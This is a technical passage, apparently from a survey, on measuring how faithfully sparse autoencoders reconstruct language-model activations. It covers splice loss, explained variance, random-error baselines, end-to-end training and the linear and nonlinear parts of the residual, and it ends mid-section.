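Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. Each has about 25,000 latents, and he trained them on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty. He considered the spliced loss a better guide than squared error to whether the reconstruction keeps the information that the model needs. The intact model's loss was about 3.3, and with any one of the SAEs spliced in it stayed below 3.6. Six of the twelve show the pattern:

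| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

The two scores rank several layers differently. Layer 3 has about five percentage points more explained variance than layer 9, but a slightly worse spliced loss. Layer 11 also has more explained variance than layer 9, but its spliced loss is the worst of all twelve layers.

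Bloom described these reconstruction scores as pretty good. A reader objected that a rise of 0.3 is substantial. It is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, which has almost seven times as many parameters. The rise also came from only one layer's SAE, and the errors might add up if someone spliced in all twelve SAEs at once.

Another participant thought the comparison was probably about right but couldn't be exact. The Pythia figures are based on a different text collection and tokenizer, and GPT-2 has no smaller version to compare with. Bloom accepted the criticism and suggested changing the claim to say that the scores were good compared with his group's previous results.

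### Answering questions with reconstructed activations

A rise in average loss doesn't show which abilities got worse. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) therefore evaluated GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from each of two reading tests, with these SAEs spliced in one layer at a time.

In Lambada, the model must supply the missing word at the end of a short passage. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small answered 26.6% of the questions correctly. Splicing in an SAE at early layers hardly changed this accuracy, but splicing at late layers reduced it appreciably. Cross-entropy on the questions was about the same whether the SAE was spliced in at layer 10 or layer 11, but the model answered fewer correctly with layer 11 spliced. The model sometimes answered correctly even though the SAE had lowered the probability of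 the correct word, presumably because the probabilities of competing words had fallen more.

In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and predicts a missing noun in the next one. GPT-2 small scored 41.9% without splicing. This time, splicing an early layer did the most damage, reducing accuracy to about zero, while splicing a later layer preserved about two thirds of the original accuracy.

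Passage length explains most of the reversal. Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the children's stories are longer. When Anders and Bloom ran the SAEs on 1,024-token stretches of ordinary web text, reconstruction error, the number of active latents and splice loss all stayed reasonable up to about 128 tokens and then rose steeply, with layers 1 to 4 worst affected. A reader suggested that the SAEs could not represent positions absent from their training data, since GPT-2 adds a separate vector to its input for each position. Anders and Bloom found this plausible for layer 0 but doubted that it explained the later layers, where activations are about ten times larger.

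The published scores hold only for text like that used to compute them, so someone studying the geometry of these dictionaries on long prompts would be working with reconstructions much worse than the scores indicate. Chaining SAEs adds another error. Replacing the activations at one layer usually made the SAEs at later layers less accurate, and the layer 9 SAE was less accurate whichever earlier layer was replaced.

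### Splice loss as lost pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Its loss recovered is 98.2%, but they report this figure only in a footnote because they consider the zeroed baseline too lenient. In the main text, they report how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, which is 10% of GPT-4's compute.

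Converting an increase in loss into an equivalent reduction in compute requires a curve of loss against pretraining compute for models of the same family. The curve gives the compute at which a model would have the same loss as the full model with the reconstructions spliced in. Dividing this by the full model's compute gives the fraction that remains. For example, if cutting compute tenfold raises the loss by 0.3 throughout the relevant range, a dictionary that raises the loss by 0.15 leaves the equivalent of 32% of the compute, one that raises it by 0.3 leaves 10%, and one that raises it by 0.6 leaves 1%. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 11, these dictionaries would have recovered 98.6%, 97.3% and 94.5% of the loss.

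*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeats the 10% figure to show how much performance is lost by using interpretable latents. In a forum discussion, one researcher guessed that most SAEs would reduce a model's performance to that of a model trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. The researcher had to guess because most papers didn't give enough information to convert the loss into compute.

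Critics doubted that the measure was practical. The member of the Gated SAE team pointed out that calculating it requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE. The measure also seemed to transfer poorly between parts of the network. Splicing in a reconstruction of an attention layer's output (which moves information between tokens) raises the loss only a little, while doing the same for an MLP (which processes each token separately) raises it more, and for the residual stream, most.

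The reply was that many model families include smaller models, which take little compute compared with the largest one. Any reconstruction-based score would also differ between parts of the network, because some parts carry more important information than others. The critic then withdrew the objection about transfer, since one can rescale the compute figure for each part, just as loss recovered rescales cross-entropy.

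The argument for the compute measure is stronger when comparing models. Reducing a loss of 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more compute than reducing 5.0 to 4.5, so an equal rise in loss undoes more learning in a stronger model. KL divergence has the same weakness as the raw rise in loss. A small part of GPT-4 may be enough to predict the easy tokens, so its predictions might change little even if the splice destroyed most of its internal structure. Some researchers accept this argument but still report the raw rise in loss, because a trustworthy curve relating loss to compute is hard to obtain.

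### A floor under the reconstruction error

A larger dictionary reconstructs better, and Gao and colleagues measured how quickly. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 with the best use of a given amount of compute, they fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084},$$

where $L$ is the FVU and $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At $C = 10^{-5}$ the formula gives 0.24. Extrapolated far beyond their experiments, to an SAE that costs as much to train as GPT-4 itself, it gives 0.15.

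They had doubts about this formula. A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from and so reconstructs more easily, which makes comparisons across widths unfair. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted the result to the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

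The second term doesn't contain $n$, so no increase in width reduces it. It gives these values of the FVU:

| Active latents | 100,000 latents | 1 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

An FVU of 0.20 still allows a typical distance to change by up to 63%. If the fit is right, widening the dictionary while keeping 32 active latents will never bring this worst case below 63%.

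The last column is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train their 16-million-latent SAE long enough to include it in this series. Including a constant term fitted the data substantially better, although they had at first expected none because an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct perfectly. They suspect that part of each activation has little structure for a dictionary to learn. They also found that, at a fixed $k$, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error.

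A lower squared error usually meant a smaller splice loss. For SAEs of one design, on one layer and with $k$ fixed, splice loss and KL divergence both followed a power law in the squared error as the dictionary grew. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than the other designs did. Gao and colleagues found no clear relation between reconstruction error and splice loss across the layers of GPT-2 small. The final layers had a lower FVU than the layers just before them, but splicing SAEs into the final layers damaged predictions more.

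### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Most recent evaluations of language-model SAEs report both reconstruction and cross-entropy scores, and the zeroed baseline is still in use despite criticism of it. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench protocol for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and reports explained variance and the share of cross-entropy loss recovered relative to zeroed activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports explained variance and the model's actual cross-entropy with the SAE reconstruction spliced in, averaging both over 128,000 tokens.

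In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank the rise in loss after splicing above explained variance, because explained variance does not account for how an error affects the model downstream. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target of 80 or 160 active at once, and set aside a billion tokens for evaluation.

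Their results give some support to that ranking:

- On Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over layers, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the spliced loss. The additional latents apparently captured something that takes up little variance and that the model uses.
- Explained variance on the same model was substantial at nearly every layer. In the residual stream, however, the spliced model recovered markedly less of its performance at layers 2 to 4 than at the first two layers, and recovery then improved gradually with depth.
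- On Qwen3-4B, SAEs for attention outputs had high explained variance, while those for MLP outputs in the middle layers had notably less. The MLP SAEs nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better.

Some papers still favor squared error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes squared error and explained variance as the most natural measures of reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its primary measure for an SAE with 8,192 latents on an image model, and concludes from a score of 0.9978 that the SAE preserves most of the information. That score corresponds to an FVU of 0.0022, which limits the change in a typical distance to about 7%. But a structure with less than 0.22% of the variance could be missing entirely, and explained variance doesn't show whether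 the image model depends on that structure.

### What splicing can miss about geometry

A splice test has the opposite blind spot. For a small error $e$ in one activation, the KL divergence between the intact and the spliced prediction at that token is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F\, e .$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. Suppose its value is 40 along one direction and 0.02 along a perpendicular direction. An error of 0.1 along either direction adds 0.01 to the squared error, but it adds 0.2 to the KL divergence along the first and only 0.0001 along the second. A cluster or curve lying along the second direction could disappear from the reconstructions without visibly changing the splice loss.

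After its last layer, GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard length before predicting a token. A dictionary that reproduced every activation at half its length would therefore leave the predictions the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and its splice loss would be zero. Its FVU would be 0.25 if the activations average to zero, and every distance between reconstructed activations would be half the true one.

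Averaging over ordinary text also hides errors in rare concepts. If one token in a thousand is a weekday, and collapsing the circle of weekdays raises the loss by 0.5 at each of those tokens, the overall splice loss rises by only 0.0005, which is small compared with the splice loss of about 0.02 for even the best of Bloom's SAEs.

A large splice loss can come from activations unrelated to the structure under study. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct this activation very accurately in relative terms, but that the splice damages predictions more there than elsewhere. That damage has little to do with, for example, how the model arranges weekdays in the middle of a sentence.

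A researcher can avoid the dilution by splicing only on prompts about the concept in question, but narrow tests are easier to pass. In the discussion of Bloom's dictionaries, the reader who had raised the Pythia comparison argued that almost any decomposition reconstructs well on a narrow enough set of texts, and that a dictionary that fails on the full range of text probably hasn't found the variables the network computes with. Others replied that explaining a narrow task doesn't require competitive loss on all text, and that large models may consist of many separate heuristics anyway. For a claim about weekdays, the narrow test at least covers the relevant tokens, and varying the surrounding text makes it harder to pass by accident.

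Training a dictionary directly on the effect of splicing wouldn't necessarily make its geometry more faithful. Gao and colleagues mention a proposal by Braun and colleagues (2024) to train SAEs on downstream KL divergence instead of squared error. Training on KL divergence alone wouldn't penalize distorted distances in directions that don't affect the output, so the dictionary's geometry could be less faithful even as its splice loss improved.

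A small splice loss on varied text is therefore evidence that the reconstructions keep most of what the model uses to predict the next token, and a large splice loss is evidence that they lose some of it. Splice loss alone cannot separate the effect of an error's size from the effect of its direction. That requires a comparison with random errors of the same size.

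## Reconstruction errors compared with random errors of the same size in GPT-2

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared reconstruction errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2 small, using the residual-stream dictionaries that Bloom had published. The reconstruction errors changed the model's predictions two to four times as much. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later reproduced the gap but found that most of it came from the kind of random error Gurnee had used.

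### Gurnee's test

For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee computed the length of the residual, $\varepsilon = \|x - \hat{x}\|$. He then ran the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and again with

$$x_\varepsilon = x + \varepsilon u ,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. Both replacements are equally far from the original, so they have the same squared error and the same explained variance. He did this for 2 million tokens (16,000 passages of 128 tokens), one layer at a time, and measured how far each replacement moved the predictions.

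In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher for the reconstructions than for the random points, depending on the layer, and the rise in cross-entropy was two to four times higher. For a separate set of SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because an attention output is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

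Gurnee tested in two ways whether shrinkage caused the reconstruction's high KL divergence. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length, while keeping its direction, produced a KL divergence of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length raised the KL divergence slightly. The high KL divergence therefore came from the reconstruction's direction.

Another possible cause was that an SAE makes similar errors on neighbouring tokens, which could build up through the later layers, while independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32 and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens, averaging over 16,000 passages. The reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random point at token 32, and also at the next token except in layer 11.

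The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for reconstructions, so a few extreme tokens didn't cause the gap either. The size of the gap varied a lot between tokens. For each token at position 48, Gurnee compared the reconstruction at layer 6 with 500 random points at the same distance. Many reconstructions had about the same KL divergence as a typical random point, and many others had a far higher one. A token's frequency didn't correlate with its gap. The best predictor he found was the gap for the same token at other layers, which suggests that some tokens in some contexts are consistently hard for SAEs.

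He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that lowering the squared error further might not make them more faithful. He also proposed that everyone who evaluates an SAE report its KL divergence alongside that of random errors.

### Why a random error does little damage

Gurnee's random errors were isotropic, meaning they were equally likely to point in any direction. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so an isotropic error typically puts only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 3.6%, of its length along any given direction. If the later layers use a limited number of directions, such an error barely changes the activation along any of them.

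The Fisher matrix $F$ of the model's sensitivities makes this more precise. Averaged over isotropic errors of length $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{tr} F}{768} ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr} F / 768$ is the model's average sensitivity over all directions. Suppose that the model is equally sensitive to every direction in a subspace of $k$ dimensions and ignores the rest. An error that lies entirely inside the subspace then causes $768/k$ times the KL divergence of an isotropic error of the same length. Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would correspond to subspaces of about 350 and 170 dimensions. The approximation is only good for small errors, and real sensitivities are not all-or-nothing, but the example shows that a gap of this size doesn't require anything peculiar to SAEs. It is enough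 that their errors stay in the part of the space that the model uses.

Gurnee listed this explanation first among his hypotheses. Another was that the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing features that are active on nearly every token. For example, GPT-2's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so accurately reconstructing a token's position alone might take 20 active latents.

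One commenter thought the result might be tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. On this view, later layers treat small changes in most directions as noise and suppress them. If an SAE has learned the true feature directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error is concentrated on a few features and is not suppressed, while a random error is spread thinly over all of them. Gurnee thought the basic argument made sense but that the full explanation was more complicated, because the argument implies that reconstructions should always be among the most damaging points at their distance, and many were not.

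### Random errors that resemble real activations

A fairer comparison needs random errors in directions along which activations vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied such directions but did not test SAE errors. They gave GPT-2 10-token passages, perturbed the last token's activation near the start of the network, and measured the change in the predictions. Some perturbations pointed towards the activation of an unrelated passage, and others towards an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

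Isotropic perturbations were rejected as a baseline because they had much less effect than the other two kinds. Perturbations towards real activations changed the predictions soonest. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees, an effect the paper calls an activation plateau. Around artificial activations, the predictions changed immediately.

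Moving from an activation $x$ towards another activation $y$ has a side effect, however:

$$x + \alpha (y - x) = (1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha y .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, everything the original activation represented becomes 30% weaker. If $x$ and $y$ have equal lengths and are at right angles, the perturbation's component in the direction opposite to $x$ is 71% as long as the whole perturbation. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily weaken the original activation this way, so Lee and Heimersheim considered the comparison unfair. They instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to $x$, either both real or both artificial. If activations are sums of feature directions, such a difference is also a sum of feature directions, some with negative strengths.

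They tested all these directions on about 2 million tokens, perturbing every token's activation at layer 6 by lengths of up to 101. (Two real activations at that layer are 82 apart on average.) The table lists the directions from least to most effective.

| Direction of the perturbation | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | Weakest |
| Difference of two artificial activations | Clearly stronger than isotropic |
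| Difference of two real activations | About the same as for two artificial ones |
| From the original towards an artificial activation | Stronger than either difference |
| From the original towards a real activation | Strongest |

Real activations thus had almost no advantage over artificial ones once the original was no longer subtracted. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions, since this effect might explain much of them.

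Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. Reconstructions again changed the predictions much more than isotropic errors did, but differences between unrelated activations, scaled to the length of the SAE's error, came much closer to matching the reconstructions' effect. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the scaled differences produced nearly the same KL divergence, for SAEs from two groups and at several sparsity levels. At other layers, described in Lee's longer forum write-up, the reconstructions sometimes changed the predictions more than the scaled differences did and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim don't know why the layers differ, and they used averages throughout, which can hide the badly reconstructed tokens that Gurnee found.

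The original measurement holds up, but the errors no longer seem pathological on average. An SAE's error does about as much damage as an ordinary difference of the same length between activations. The errors are still not random, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones assembled from an SAE's latents. The artificial activations had similar effects on the model only when they matched real ones in sparsity and in the cosine similarities between their latents. Even then they had weaker plateaus, so the model does not treat sums of latents exactly like real activations. This is evidence that the angles between decoder directions, and which latents occur together,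 affect the model's response. An arbitrary selection of latents is therefore a poor imitation of an activation.

Plateaus also make the distance between two activations a poor guide to how much their effects differ. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes how moving gradually from one input's activation to another's can cause almost no downstream change for most of the way and then a sudden jump.

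### Training on the model's output

If the model cares about some errors more than others, one remedy is to train the dictionary on the errors it cares about. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, all with an L1 penalty on the latents:

- The local SAE minimizes squared error at its own layer, as usual.
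- The end-to-end SAE ignores squared error and minimizes the KL divergence after splicing.
- The downstream SAE also minimizes KL divergence, but adds the squared error between the spliced and the intact activations at all later layers.

The third kind exists because an end-to-end SAE might reach the right prediction through computations in the later layers that the intact model doesn't use for that input. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but at the same L0 both output-trained SAEs had less than 45% of the local SAE's splice loss. The table below compares three SAEs at layer 6 with similar splice losses. The last column gives the average length of a reconstruction relative to its activation, excluding the first token of each text.

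| SAE | Splice loss | L0 | Latents in use | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 28 | 22,000 | 0.31 |
| Downstream | 0.125 | 37 | 15,000 | 0.56 |

A reconstruction 31% as long as the original activation must have an error at least 69% as long. The squared error therefore averages at least 48% of an activation's squared length for the end-to-end SAE and at least 19% for the downstream SAE. The shortening does little harm to GPT-2's output because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. Both output-trained SAEs also reproduced the directions of activations much less accurately than the local SAE did. Distances measured between these reconstructions would be much less accurate than the splice losses suggest.

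The training objective also changed how the decoder directions were arranged. Braun and colleagues measured each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.17 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE. The local directions were more tightly clustered, apparently because local SAEs divide one broad feature into many narrow ones. For example, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "Directed by" and "killed by", whereas the downstream SAE's latents for "by" responded to the word in a broad range of contexts.

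Some of the local SAE's geometry also reflected variation that the model hardly uses. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues mapped the decoder directions and found a region with 593 local latents and only 2 downstream latents. The local latents had no obvious common meaning but all pointed away from the first principal component of the activations. To test whether the model used this component, Braun and colleagues replaced its value at every position after the first with the value from another text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading components. The local SAE had reproduced the component because it accounts for a lot of variance. A researcher clustering the local dictionary would have found a large, well-defined group that has little to do with the model's predictions.

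Output training isn't a general solution for geometry, though. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different directions, so a finding about their angles might not hold after retraining. Local and downstream SAEs were much more consistent. Lee and Heimersheim also found that, at similar L0, perturbing activations along end-to-end directions affected the output less than perturbing them along local ones, the opposite of what they had expected. When they extended the end-to-end SAE's errors beyond their original length, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Lee suspects that these SAEs lower the KL divergence by placing their errors outside the region where activations normally lie, which may be the opposite of what we want from a feature dictionary. It is unclear whether this applies to downstream SAEs.

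### Experiments on newer models

Gurnee warned that his result might be specific to GPT-2. Later experiments on newer models have focused more on the remedy than on the comparison with random errors, but they give indirect evidence that the direction of an error matters in those models too.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M with squared error, then used an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This short final stage reduced the splice loss by 20 to 50%, and at most sparsity levels it matched or beat training on both objectives throughout. Small trainable corrections to the SAE or the language model also helped, but combining them with the final stage added little. A rank-2 correction, which can change the SAE's weights in only a very restricted way, achieved more than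 half of the improvement. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. For ReLU SAEs, single latents became better at detecting known concepts, but removing selected latents became less effective at correcting a biased classifier. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on KL divergence can help SmolLM2 transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

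In *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), splicing improved the predictions. For each token, the method replaces the activation at one chosen layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction. With 64 active latents, the splice loss was $-0.20$, compared with $+0.10$ for an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But their method uses the true next token to choose the layer. The activation itself depends only on the preceding text, as they point out, but the choice of layer can still carry information about the next token. The negative splice loss is therefore weak evidence that the reconstructions are better than the originals.

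### Equal error and unequal geometry

For someone studying geometry, an error that resembles ordinary variation between activations can be worse than isotropic noise. Consider a dictionary for GPT-2 small with an FVU of 0.15, and a circle of weekdays in a plane that holds 10% of the variance. The FVU inside the plane depends on where the errors go:

| How the squared error is distributed | FVU in the plane |
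|---|---|
| Evenly over all 768 dimensions | 0.004 |
| In proportion to the activations' variance | 0.15 |
| Two thirds of it in the plane | 1.00 |

The circle is nearly perfect in the first case and can be lost entirely in the last. Lee and Heimersheim's results make the second case a more reasonable default than the first, although equal KL divergences don't prove that two kinds of error have the same distribution. Isotropic errors distort a structure with very little variance more than proportional errors do. If the plane held only 0.01% of the variance, isotropic errors would give an FVU of 3.9 there and obscure the circle, while proportional errors would still give 0.15.

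Two dictionaries with the same FVU can thus differ greatly in how safe they are to analyse. A KL divergence well above that of realistic random errors is a reason to distrust a dictionary, because its errors are concentrated where the model is sensitive. A low KL divergence is less informative, since the end-to-end SAEs had small effects on predictions despite large errors in the activations. Researchers have to examine the residual to find out whether a particular structure has survived.

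## What the residual contains in Gemma and Llama dictionaries

Researchers often call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark studied it in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of a typical residual, which suggests that the dictionaries miss some subspaces almost entirely, in addition to making small errors everywhere.

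A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), found the term applied to three different quantities. One comes from a study that replaced parts of an 18-layer model with sparse approximations and traced how influence flows from input to output. About 39% of the weighted paths ran through the approximations' errors. That figure isn't comparable with an FVU, which measures unexplained variance in activations.

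### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000.

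The first regression uses the activation to predict the squared length of the residual, which measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs that activation. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains, was 70 to 95% and was lowest in the first and last few layers. Other predictors, including the token's identity, the number of active latents and the length of the activation, did much worse in most layers.

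This could be because a linear function can predict the squared length of a sparse sum exactly if the features are at right angles to each other and each has a fixed strength. In the red triangle example, the activations $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(3,3)$ have squared lengths 9, 9 and 18, which equal their inner products with $(3,3)$. If the residual consists mostly of features that the dictionary hasn't learned, and they overlap little, its squared length should be nearly linear in the activation too.

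The second regression predicts the residual itself:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + b ,$$

where the matrix $B$ and the offset $b$ minimize the squared error. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72%, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. These figures are averages over the entries of the vector, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that such an average need not equal the share of the total error. If one entry holds 90% of the error and has an $R^2$ of 0.2, while another holds 10% and has an $R^2$ of 0.8, the average is 0.5 but the regression predicts only 26% of the total.

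### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the residual in two. The *linear error* is the predicted part, $Bx + b$, and the *nonlinear error* is the remainder. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that is still missing after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\bigl(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + b\bigr).$$

Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.20 and the regression predicts half of its total error. The linear error then accounts for 0.10 of the variance, and the nonlinear FVU is also 0.10. Adding the linear error back would raise explained variance from 0.80 to 0.90, but the reconstruction would no longer be a sparse sum of latents.

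PCA shows why a linearly predictable residual suggests that a dictionary is missing subspaces. If a linear autoencoder keeps three of five principal components, its residual is the activation's projection onto the other two. Projection is linear, so a linear regression on the activation predicts the whole residual.

For an SAE, consider one principal component with variance $v$, and let $f$ be the dictionary's FVU along it. If the residual is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the residual's variance is $fv$, and so is its covariance with the activation. The regression along that component therefore has

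$$R^2 = \frac{(fv)^2}{fv \cdot v} = f .$$

If errors along different components are also uncorrelated, the $R^2$ for the whole residual is the average of $f$ over components, weighted by each component's share of the error. A dictionary that misses 20% of the variance along every component has an $R^2$ of 0.20. An $R^2$ of 0.50 at the same overall FVU requires the error to be less evenly spread across components. For example, the dictionary could completely miss components that hold 8.6% of the variance and have an FVU of 0.125 along every other component.

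The natural baseline for $R^2$ is thus the FVU, not zero. An evenly spread error with an FVU of 0.15 would give an $R^2$ of 15%, the lowest value reported. The evidence for missing subspaces is stronger in an SAE that Engels and colleagues examined more closely, which has 16,000 latents and was trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so about half of its error was linearly predictable. If the error were evenly spread, only about 31% would have been predictable, because the SAE's FVU is about 0.31 according to a curve they fitted to SAEs at that layer.

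Shrinkage could also make a residual predictable, since a reconstruction of $0.9x$ leaves a residual of $0.1x$. The cosine between the linear error and the activation would then be close to 1, but the measured value was about 0.5. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, although an FVU of 0.20 makes them 11% shorter even when $\gamma$ is 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) later found $\gamma$ close to 1 for Gemma Scope in tests on Gemma 2.

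### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues tested whether the split is meaningful by training a new SAE on each part of the layer 20 dictionary's residual. The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error about 0.59. They then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE and predict from the descriptions where the latents would fire. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the latents learned from the linear error.

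Both differences are in the direction expected if the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, but they are small. An SAE could still explain about 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure. Both comparisons also depend on a single original dictionary.

The regression for squared length gave broader evidence, from 329 SAEs. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. The regression predicted the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly, as one would expect of sums of many weakly overlapping features.

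Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, this reversed some of the increase in cross-entropy, roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear error may have contributed slightly more than its share.

### Larger dictionaries and better encoders

A wider dictionary mainly reduces the linear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew at the same L0. In the other layers tested, it fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Raising L0 lowered the nonlinear FVU.

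For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted curve as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. This comes to 0.31 for 16,000 latents, 0.25 for 131,000 and 0.22 for a million. The constant, 0.186, is an extrapolation like the one in Gao and colleagues' scaling law. It is larger than the nonlinear FVU at that layer, so if both trends continue, even an extremely wide dictionary will leave some linear error.

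Larger dictionaries also have high error on the same text as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The $R^2$ was high, though lower for SAEs that were further apart in size. In a sample of 100 tokens, the per-token linear error shrank as width increased, while the per-token nonlinear error hardly changed. Switching to a larger dictionary will therefore probably not fix a context that a small one reconstructs badly.

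Another possible remedy is a better encoder. An SAE's encoder picks the active latents and their strengths in one pass, which is fast but not optimal. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code as a structured error, largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. Inference-time optimisation replaces the encoder with a search. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed and searched with gradient pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. They used as many latents for each activation as the original encoder had.

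The search reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. It probably corrected easy errors, such as strengths that were slightly too low. The result is evidence that the encoder causes little of the nonlinear error, but it doesn't rule out errors in the decoder directions, which the search couldn't change.

SAEs for earlier parts of the network helped a little more. Their outputs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6 to 10% of the whole residual. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but some of that is expected because the nonlinear error is defined partly in terms of the reconstruction.

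### Four explanations for the residual

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which each activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. If the dictionary has learned features 1 to $m$, the residual is

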